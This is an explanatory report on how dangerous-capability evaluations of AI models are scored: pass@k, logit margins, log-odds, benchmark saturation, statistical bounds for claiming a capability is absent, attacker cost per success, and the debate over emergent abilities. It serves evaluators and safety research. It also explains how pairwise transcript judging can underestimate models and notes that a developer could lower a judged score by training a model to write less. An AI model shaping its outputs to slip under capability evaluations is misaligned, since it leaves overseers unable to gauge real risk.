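# Bounded and unbounded scores in dangerous-capability evaluations

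## What are bounded and unbounded scores?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and some institutes run them too. The results matter because many developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards or a halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of these policies, quotes one whose "High" threshold covers capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and whose "Critical" threshold covers those that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

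Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is a fairly typical example of using test results in a release decision. Meta tested a 32-billion-parameter model, built to write and reason about code, on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It ran the same tests on three open models that anyone could already download. The new model scored about the same as those models or lower. Meta concluded that it added no frontier risk beyond what already existed, and published the weights.

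Every capability result in that assessment is a percentage or a count out of a fixed total. These are bounded scores, which have a fixed lowest and highest value. A model that passes everything gets 100%, and a better model can't score higher. An unbounded score has no fixed highest value. Several unbounded scores come from the same answers as the bounded ones, so this report explains bounded scores first.

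### Accuracy and the chance floor

The simplest bounded score is accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Developers often measure it on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, so the test can be public without revealing the hazardous information itself. Amazon's Nova Premier model scored 0.84 on the biology questions and 0.66 on the chemistry questions, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025).

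Each of those questions has four options, so a model that guesses blindly will get about a quarter of them right. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) takes this chance floor to be one divided by the number of options, assuming the model always answers. The usable range of a four-option test therefore runs from about 0.25 to 1, and a score of 0.66 is roughly 55% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The general reasoning tasks that Kearns studied have between 2 and 19 options, so their floors range from 50% to about 5%. An accuracy of 55% is barely better than guessing on a two-option task but quite good on a task with 19.

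The floor also depends on what counts as correct. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's use of the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions with four to ten candidate statements each. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false one. A random set of statements would be correct about one time in 15 with four statements, and one time in 1,023 with ten. Reflection's Beam model scored 48.5%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, reports that 33% exceeds the median score of expert biologists on questions matched to their expertise. A score of 48.5% on WMDP would be a much weaker result.

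Small decisions about how to grade answers also affect the score. Some models copied a literal dollar sign from the answer template, which caused the scoring software to mark clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring to avoid underestimating those models.

### Pass rates and pass@k

For tasks that a model has to carry out, such as writing a working program or breaking into a test server, the usual score is the pass rate, which is the share of attempts or tasks that the model completes. Like accuracy, it runs from 0 to 1, but random guessing would usually score close to 0 because it is very unlikely to produce, for example, a working program.

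Models often sample their output with some randomness, so a second attempt at the same task can go differently from the first. The score pass@k takes account of this. It is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Running exactly k attempts per task gives a noisy figure, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generated a larger number n of attempts (200 in their case), counted the c successes, and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

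pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler method, raising the observed failure rate to the power k and subtracting the result from 1, gives estimates that are too low on average.

The score can vary greatly with k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Codex, a code-writing model, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

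Meta used pass@10 for its hacking tests, reasoning that real attackers have multiple opportunities. Its model solved 10 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public collection of professional-level hacking exercises, for a score of 25%. Meta ran ten attempts per challenge, so n and k were equal, and the formula gave a challenge the same full credit whether the model solved it once or ten times. If attempts are independent, a challenge that a model solves 10% of the time has a 65% chance of counting as solved under pass@10, and one that it solves 30% of the time has a 97% chance. So pass@k is good at detecting rare successes, but it reaches its ceiling well before the model is reliable.

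### Logits and the logit margin

A pass or a fail is the end of a longer calculation. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token that could come next it computes a raw number, the logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all candidates:

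probability of token i = e^(logit i) / sum of e^(logit j) over all tokens j

This step is the softmax function. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the result, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. A single logit therefore means little by itself, and what matters is the differences between logits.

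The most useful difference for a multiple-choice question is the logit margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. If the model answers greedily, always giving the option with the highest logit, it passes the item exactly when the margin is above zero (leaving ties aside). The evaluation software behind the scores that Kearns analysed takes the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can never fail to answer. Accuracy on such a test is the share of items with a positive margin, so an item with a margin of 0.01 adds as much to it as an item with a margin of 10.

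Heimersheim and Nanda use a measure similar to the margin, the logit difference, in research that traces which internal parts of a model produce an answer. For the logit difference, the experimenter chooses the wrong answer in advance, such as "John" when the correct name is "Mary". The margin instead uses the wrong answer with the highest logit, which can differ between models. Both measures equal a difference between log-probabilities because the softmax denominator cancels out, so an evaluator who can see log-probabilities but not raw logits can still compute a margin.

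### Log-odds and the S-shaped curve

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at p = 0.5, positive above that and negative below, and it stretches the range between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. The way back is

p = 1/(1 + e^−x)

where x is the log-odds. Plotted against x, this gives an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

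With two options, the log-odds of the correct answer equals the logit margin. If the logits are 3 for the correct answer and 1 for the wrong one, the margin is 2, the probability of the correct answer is 0.88, and its log-odds is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. With four options, the two scores differ. If the correct answer still has a logit of 3 and each of the three wrong ones has a logit of 1, the margin is still 2, because it depends only on the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong one. But the three wrong answers together have a larger share of the probability, so the correct answer's probability falls to 0.71 and its log-odds to 0.90.

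The log-odds on a four-option item is lower than the margin by up to ln 3, or about 1.10, so the two can have opposite signs. With logits of 1.5, 1, 1 and 1, the margin is +0.5 and a greedy model passes, although it assigns the correct answer a probability of only 0.35 and a log-odds of −0.60. A model that sampled its answer from those probabilities would fail the item about two times in three. These figures assume that the evaluator considers only the four answer letters. Beam has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, and any probability on the other tokens lowers the log-odds further.

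The slope of the S-shaped curve at probability p is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 in the middle and shrinks towards zero at either end, so the same gain in log-odds raises the probability by very different amounts depending on where the model starts.

| Starting probability | Starting log-odds | Slope p(1 − p) | Probability after adding 1 to the log-odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
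| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.2500 | 0.731 | 23.1 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.0475 | 0.981 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.996 | 0.6 |

The gains are a little smaller than the slopes suggest because the curve flattens as it rises. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about components inside a model, where adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a more extreme case in *Forbidden Facts*, which studies how the language model Llama-2 suppresses a correct answer when its instructions forbid it. They needed a scale that would register changes in probability near 0 and near 1, such as a rise from 99% to 99.9999%. That rise is less than one percentage point, but it reduces the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million, and it requires the answer's logit to increase by 9.22 with all other logits held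 constant.

The figure of 9.22 is the difference between the two log-odds, 13.82 and 4.60, and Wang and colleagues prove that this is no accident. The odds of an answer are e^(its logit) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the other tokens. Add an amount c to the answer's logit and leave the rest alone, and the odds grow by a factor of e^c, so the log-odds grows by exactly c. This holds for any number of options, though the starting values of margin and log-odds may differ. Plain log-probabilities would not have helped here. They spread out values close to 0, but between 99% and 99.9999% they move by only 0.01. (Wang and colleagues also give log-odds in base 10, where the same step is about 4 units, so it is worth checking the base before comparing figures across papers.)

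### Three kinds of unbounded score

People use "unbounded" for at least three different things, and the differences matter more than the shared label.

One such score is a margin measured on each item, which records how far the model was from changing its answer, whether or not that answer was right. A 200-question test then yields 200 margins, whereas accuracy is based only on 200 passes and fails.

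Another unbounded score is the log-odds of an overall pass rate. Anyone can compute it from a published pass rate; for example, 90% becomes ln 9, or 2.20. It looks like a margin and has the same range, but it is calculated from a single number for the whole test. It also differs from an average of item-level log-odds. If a model passes two items with probabilities 0.5 and 0.999, the average pass rate is about 0.75, which has a log-odds of 1.10, while the average of the two items' log-odds is 3.45.

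Taking the log-odds of a pass rate can still be useful. Kearns wanted to estimate the abilities behind the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. He transformed the scores with ln((score − floor)/(1 − score)), a version of the log-odds that allows for the chance floor. His statistical model fitted the transformed scores better because its straight-line relationships suited the new spacing, and one standard measure of misfit fell from 0.089 to 0.068. But the transformation leaves the models in the same order on every task, and a reader who has the percentages can calculate it. The formula also has no value for a model that scores below the floor, as weak models sometimes do by chance.

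**Margins on individual items add information that a pass rate lacks, while the log-odds of a pass rate only puts the same information on a different scale.** Suppose two models both answer all 100 questions on a test correctly, one with margins around 0.1 and the other with margins around 5. Both have a pass rate of 100% and infinite log-odds, so only the margins distinguish them, if they can be trusted. An evaluator can calculate a greedy model's accuracy by counting the positive margins, but can't recover the margins from the accuracy.

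The last kind is a quantity with no natural ceiling. One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It has no ceiling because there is always a longer task. Another example is speed-up, which is how many times faster people finish a piece of work with a model's help. Both require timing people at work, which a pass rate doesn't, so neither is just a pass rate converted to an unbounded scale.

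Ability is the third example. It comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around tests for humans, and it places models and test items on one scale:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model passes an item half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty, and each further unit of ability raises the log-odds of passing by one. The version Kearns describes adds a minimum pass rate to account for guessing and a term for how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones.

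In the simple form of this equation, two models that take the same items and pass the same number of them receive the same ability estimate, whichever items they passed. On a single fixed test, ability is therefore another respacing of the pass rate, and the best-fitting estimate for a model that passes every item is again infinite. The equation is more useful when models have taken different tests that have some items or some models in common. The item difficulties then link the tests, so an evaluator can add harder items and keep measuring on the same scale.

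## What can a test still show when a model passes everything, or nothing?

Harder items keep a test useful, but they take time to write and check, and new models are often released before the items are ready. In the meantime, evaluators have to interpret scores at or near 100%, or scores of 0% on a test that is still too hard. These scores still carry some information. How much depends mainly on how many attempts they are based on and, for high scores, on whether the evaluator recorded how the model solved each task.

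### Saturation and stagnation

A test is saturated when its scores lie so close to a limit that they no longer separate the models of interest. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens at the top of the scale. They call a test saturated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. Their definition doesn't depend on human performance, since a test may still separate two models that both beat people.

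If the best models have similar scores well below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call the test stagnated instead. Stagnation can be temporary, because a new kind of model may score clearly higher than the rest. In slides for the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example. Similarly, a dangerous-capability test on which every current model scores 0% could still reveal differences between the next models.

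To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise in their scores:

R = (s1 − s5) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here s1 and s5 are the two models' scores, and the standard error of the gap is √((s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / √n) for a test with n items. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues label values of at least 0.7 as high saturation and values of at least 0.9 as very high.

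The formula uses √n where an ordinary standard error would use n, because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items and Akhtar and colleagues didn't want test size to dominate the result. It therefore treats a 200-item test as if it had about 14 items. If the best model scores 95% on that test and the fifth-best scores 93%, the index is 0.95, or very high saturation. Using the full 200 would give 0.49, which is only moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to n for all their benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Their ranking of benchmarks therefore depends less on this choice than any count of how many are saturated.

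Of 60 text-based benchmarks, 29 count as saturated, including 14 with very high saturation. The 60 are benchmarks that developers report for their models or that researchers cite widely, plus some that fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. Some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated, because the saturation index takes the best observed score as the ceiling and would also be high if the top five models all scored around 40%.

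Several common precautions made no clear difference:

- Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, though only 4 of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence.
- Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice.
- Varied question wording did no better than fixed templates.
- Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

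Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. High or very high saturation affected 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, although the age trend on its own wasn't statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index divides by a standard error that shrinks as the test grows. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

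If models score near the ceiling of a valid test, they have mastered the task, so saturation isn't always a fault in the test. For a dangerous capability, this is a worrying but clear finding. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do, and that safeguards have to go beyond that bound by an unknown amount. A saturated test doesn't narrow down that amount for the next model, which makes it harder for a developer to decide whether to release that model.

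### Confidence bounds at 0% and 100%

The usual standard error of a pass rate p over n attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 0% or 100%, this equals zero, which would imply complete certainty even after a single attempt. An evaluator needs an exact bound instead, which is simple to derive in these two cases.

Suppose a model passes 30 attempts out of 30. If its true chance of passing each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is p^30. That probability is below 5% for any p under 0.905. The evaluator can therefore put a one-sided 95% lower bound of 90.5% on the true pass rate. The same reasoning for a model that fails all 30 attempts gives an upper bound of 9.5%. In general:

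lower bound after n passes in n attempts = 0.05^(1/n)

upper bound after no passes in n attempts = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts | Lower bound if all pass | Log-odds of that lower bound | Upper bound if none pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% | 1.05 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 90.5% | 2.25 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 3.49 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 99.0% | 4.60 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 5.81 | 0.3% |

A handy approximation for the upper bound is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

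Even on the log-odds scale, a perfect score supports only a finite lower bound, which depends entirely on how many attempts the evaluator made. Making ten times as many attempts raises that bound by about 2.3 for any model.

What the bound covers also depends on which tasks the model attempted. Thirty attempts at one task bound the pass rate for that task, while one attempt at each of 30 tasks bounds the average pass rate across the pool they came from, provided the evaluator drew them at random. That second bound doesn't extend to harder tasks outside the pool or to real attacks, which aren't random draws from it.

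Many evaluators don't report bounds. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Testing for the absence of a capability

A release decision often rests on the claim that a model can't do something dangerous, or can't do it often enough to matter. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat such a claim as a one-sided hypothesis test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p0 for the success rate, runs n independent attempts, counts k successes, and tests whether those results justify concluding that the true rate is below p0.

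At the usual 5% error rate, k successes in n attempts show that a model's success rate is below a threshold p0 if a model with a rate of exactly p0 would have at most a 5% chance of k or fewer successes. For a threshold of 10%, 29 attempts without a success are enough. For a threshold of 1%, the evaluator needs 299 attempts without a success, or 473 with no more than one.

A test can be too small to show that a model lacks a capability, even if the model fails every attempt. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 74% chance of failing 30 attempts in a row, so 30 failures can't rule out a 1% success rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the policy claims attached to those findings.

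Low power can also keep an evaluator from clearing a model that is below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% threshold, still has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. If it does, the evaluator would need more attempts before clearing it.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two further tools. The first is a sequential test. After each attempt, the evaluator compares how probable the results so far would be at two different success rates, and stops testing once the results clearly favour one of them. When the capability is absent, this needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average for the same guarantees. The second tool corrects for testing several capabilities at once, since each extra test is another chance to declare a capability absent by mistake. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number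 of tests. With ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, each capability then needs 528 attempts without a success rather than 299.

All of these numbers assume independent attempts, but in practice attempts often fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. A badly worded prompt or a broken tool can make every attempt fail, and 300 such failures provide little more evidence than one. Repeated attempts at the same task are also more alike than attempts at different tasks. If an evaluator makes 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, and results within a task have a correlation of 0.2, a standard formula from survey statistics treats the 300 attempts as equivalent to about 44 independent ones. The upper bound after no successes is then about 7% rather than 1%. The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from 300 failures, because the results don't vary.

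*HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the British government's AI Security Institute, accounts for this nested structure. But a better statistical model can't correct for weak elicitation. The bound applies to the model with the prompts and tools the evaluator used, and an attacker may have better ones.

### When a low success rate still matters

A model that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 300 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The same calculation gives the upper bound on the success rate after 300 failures, which is about 1% at 95% confidence. An evaluator who sees no successes in 300 attempts therefore hasn't ruled out a success rate that would give an attacker with 300 attempts about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

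Showing that an attacker is unlikely to succeed takes far more attempts than the attacker has. To be 95% confident that an attacker with N attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the evaluator needs about 58 × N attempts without a success. For an attacker with 300 attempts, that is roughly 17,500 attempts. Few evaluators could run that many on long tasks, which is one reason some researchers forecast from very small success probabilities instead of waiting for a success.

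Attackers pay for their attempts too. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, from a company that builds hacking tests for AI models, proposes a measure that takes this into account:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

The average cost of a success equals the average cost of a run divided by the pass rate. In one of Irregular's challenges, a model had to exploit an incorrectly used cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, so a success cost $224 on average. Irregular argues that evaluators should regard a task like this as practically solved.

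The $224 is an average, so an unlucky attacker would pay more. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an attacker would need about 175 runs, costing roughly $670, which many criminals could still afford.

Expected cost per success has no upper limit, and it can rank tasks differently from the pass rate. On another Irregular challenge, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded more often than on the cryptographic one (4.16% of runs), but the expected cost per success was higher, at $965. Part of the difference comes from the test settings, since Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps per run on the network challenge and 100 on the cryptographic one.

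The measure suits attackers who have limited money, can try many targets and lose little when an attempt fails. It works less well for a state-backed group attacking one well-defended system, where a single failure might alert the defenders or close off the route. That group needs a high chance of success within a few attempts, so the pass rate is more informative. Prices change, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars to let readers update the figures.

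When a model never succeeds, the formula for expected cost per success divides by zero. Irregular regards zero successes as a likely capability boundary, but recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before stopping. After n independent failures, the 95% upper bound on the pass rate is about 3/n, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the total spent. If a task remains unsolved after $10,000 of independent attempts, an attacker using the same setup should expect to spend at least about $3,300 per success. That lower bound would be only about 67 cents if the evaluator had stopped after $2.

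A 1% average pass rate over 100 tasks might mean that the model solves each task once in a hundred attempts, or that it always solves one task and never solves the other 99. Repeated attempts help an attacker only in the first case, so evaluators should report the pass rate for each task.

### Comparing how models succeed

When a model passes every task, evaluators can still learn from the transcripts, which record its reasoning, messages and tool use. Two models can solve the same task in noticeably different ways, and those differences might indicate how they would do on harder tasks.

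Researchers at the AI safety research programme LASR Labs, the AI Security Institute and other organisations tested this idea in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026). They simulated saturation using past models and benchmarks in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity benchmarks included Cybench, the hacking exercises that Meta used for its release decision.

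The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. They used seven or eight models from one half-year as references to make predictions about eight models from the next.
2. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it, and set the remaining, harder items aside.
3. They took up to 100 saturated items per domain and kept only the transcripts in which a model had reached the correct answer. Whether a model passed or failed therefore gave no clue to its ability.
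4. They used those transcripts to predict each newer model's ability on the harder items, and compared the prediction with an ability estimate from the model's actual results there.

As a baseline, the researchers estimated every newer model's ability as the average ability of the reference models, which is about the best guess available when every model has a perfect score. The mean squared error of this baseline was 1.37 over 16 newer models.

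The most accurate method was pairwise judging. A language model reads two correct transcripts for the same task and judges which came from the more capable model. It does this in both orders, in case it favours the first transcript. If it picks a model's transcript in w of n comparisons with a reference model, the researchers compute a smoothed log-odds, ln((w + 1)/(n − w + 1)), and convert it to a difference in ability using comparisons between reference models of known ability.

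For example, 29 wins in 38 comparisons give log-odds of ln(30/10), or 1.10. If the judge's log-odds rise by 0.5 for each unit of ability, the newer model is about 2.2 units above the reference. The final prediction is a weighted average over all references and benchmarks. This converts the share of comparisons won, which is bounded, into an unbounded ability estimate for a model whose pass rate no longer changes.

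Pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, 5.3 times lower than the baseline. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. Among simpler methods, predicting from features such as transcript length and the frequency of hedging words had a mean squared error of 0.86. Having a judge rate each transcript alone from 1 to 10 had one of 1.01, as did a method based on numerical representations of the text.

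The advantage was uneven across domains, and it shrank when the researchers used a stricter definition of saturation. Under the main definition, weaker models could still fail some "saturated" items. Under the strictest, an item was saturated only if every reference model and every newer model solved it.

| Domain | Baseline error | Pairwise judging error | Pairwise error as a share of baseline, main definition | Same share, strictest definition |
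|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 33% | 118% |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.42 | 32% | 81% |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 7% | 19% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 19% | 40% |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 | 19% | 49% |

The strictest version is closest to a test that every model passes completely, so its results are the better guide to that case. There, pairwise judging still roughly halves the overall error, but it gives no improvement in science. Even under the main definition, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Those tasks produce long transcripts with many decisions, which probably gives the judge more to compare. Pairwise judging therefore looks much more promising for hacking tests than for multiple-choice questions about biology or chemistry.

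In one published example, two models both answered a physics question correctly, and the judge preferred the one that wrote out a derivation, without noticing a mistake in it. A developer could presumably lower a model's score by training it to write less. Hiding the models' reasoning also raised the error by a factor of three to four in coding, cybersecurity and science, and companies with closed models usually hide that reasoning. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline on coding tasks with the reasoning hidden, for all six closed models the researchers tried.

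The clearest failure came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The judges and reference models dated from late 2024. In maths, the predictions' squared error was 0.24 for three newer models that don't reason this way and 6.20 for five that do. The predictions for those five were 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability too low. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts cut the error to 3.37, but the drop wasn't statistically significant and the predictions were still far off.

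The researchers check each judge by predicting one reference model's ability from the others. An evaluator couldn't have caught this error with that check, because none of the reference models was a reasoning model. An evaluator relying on pairwise judging would have underestimated the new models just as their abilities jumped, and underestimating a dangerous capability is more harmful than overestimating it.

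## Do sudden jumps in capability come from the way tests are scored?

A sudden jump complicates release decisions because a developer may see no sign of a dangerous capability in one model and find it fully developed in the next. If the jump is only in the pass rate, though, a smoother score might start rising earlier, and the developer could prepare safeguards before a model reaches a capability threshold. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how often a smoother score would help.

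### The 2023 argument about scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. Wei, Tay and colleagues argue that nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. On a typical graph, performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it.

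*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. The paper's explanation is that a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with size, but researchers often give credit only when the whole answer is right.

Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability 0.90. If errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability 0.90^30, or about 4%. At 0.99 per token, the whole answer is right 74% of the time. A gain of 9 percentage points in per-token accuracy therefore raises the pass rate by 70 points.

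Schaeffer and his co-authors combine this with a common finding about training. A model's loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the correct token, and average loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters and an answer of L tokens, they write:

loss per token = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

probability that one token is right = e^(−loss)

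probability that all L tokens are right = e^(−L × loss)

The table applies these formulas to a 30-token answer and six imaginary models, each with half the loss of the one before.

| Model | Loss per token | Probability that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of 30 | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.67 | 9.9 | 0.0006% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.82 | 5.4 | 0.25% |
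| C | 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.9 | 5% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 22% |
| E | 0.025 | 0.98 | 0.7 | 47% |
| F | 0.0125 | 0.99 | 0.4 | 69% |

On a test of 100 such questions, models A and B would most likely both score 0%, and the ability would seem to appear at C or D. The number of wrong tokens falls by almost half at every step, so that count would have shown progress from the start. An evaluator could also keep the pass rate as the score and use far more questions, since 100 failures only rule out success rates above about 3%.

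Schaeffer and his co-authors tried two changes to arithmetic tests of models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the sudden jumps in performance disappeared. When they kept the all-or-nothing score and added questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also created artificial jumps in image-recognition models by giving credit only when a model classified several images correctly in a row.

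"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only when the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. This figure is weaker evidence than the paper's experiments, because both scores are very common.

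The paper states that the independence assumption is false, though predictions based on it still resemble the published curves. It also states that models may have some truly emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further, telling Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, but the experiments support the paper's more cautious position.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that switching to another score doesn't explain the sudden rise in the score people care about. This matters for dangerous capabilities because an attacker gains little from a program that is 90% correct but doesn't run. A jump in complete successes affects victims even if some underlying ability improved smoothly, so a smooth score is useful only if it helps predict those successes.

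### Jumps that remain under smooth scores

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by training loss rather than size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one trained on less.

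On 8 of 12 datasets, performance improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four, which contained exam questions and maths word problems, models scored at chance level until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two smooth scores. One was the probability of the correct answer, which began to improve at about the same loss as accuracy. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the loss fell to 2.2 it was no better than 0.75, the score for assigning 25% to each of four options.

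A Brier score can improve without the model learning any answers. On four-option questions, a model that always chooses option A with complete confidence is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to spread its probability evenly, its score improves to 0.75. The 2023 paper used smooth Brier curves as evidence that jumps disappear, but some of that smoothness could come from models becoming less confidently wrong.

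These results show a bend in the curve rather than a jump, so an evaluator who tested often enough could see the improvement begin. But before the bend, neither smooth score showed that the models were getting closer to answering correctly. Du and colleagues checked smooth scores on only two of the four datasets, both multiple-choice. The figure of 2.2 depends on their training text and how they tokenized it, so other developers can't use it as a warning level.

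Chance in training can also cause jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

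The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with model size. But researchers usually train only one model at each size, so their results will show a jump if one model falls in the low cluster and the next larger one falls in the high cluster.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two clusters by using a score that changes smoothly, the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer. This score is closely related to exact match because one bad token is enough to make an answer wrong. The two clusters remained when they used it.

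They found something similar in a real language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its top layer 80 times with different seeds, and after each reset trained the model further on news articles mixed with a small share of exam questions. Some runs scored near 0% on the exam and others scored 25% or more. The split was also statistically significant when measured with a smooth loss. A version three times as large scored around chance or better in every run.

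The runs in the low cluster had mostly failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the split is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. The experiments also used small models, since training a frontier model hundreds of times would be far too expensive. If results for frontier models also split between training runs, a smooth score on one model might not show what another run of the same size would produce. The average loss on the training text wouldn't show the split either, because it formed a single cluster across the 80 runs.

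In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) conclude that smooth scores remove some jumps and leave others. They think both sides rely too much on benchmark curves, and would rather look for a compact mechanism inside the model that explains each ability. Researchers haven't yet done this for most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 overview, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

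### Why the correct answer's probability doesn't predict accuracy

The probability of the correct answer may rise smoothly without showing when a model will start passing. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely several scores followed the computing power used in training.

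The log-probability of the correct answer, measured against everything the model could have written, followed computing power closely. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a science test. Measuring the probability against only the listed options reduced that share to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and accuracy followed computing power even less closely.

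The correlation drops when the calculation includes the wrong options. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer of a four-option question. If each wrong option has 0.2, the model passes with a logit margin of ln(0.4/0.2), or +0.69. If a single wrong option has the remaining 0.6, the model fails with a margin of −0.41, even though the correct answer still has 0.4.

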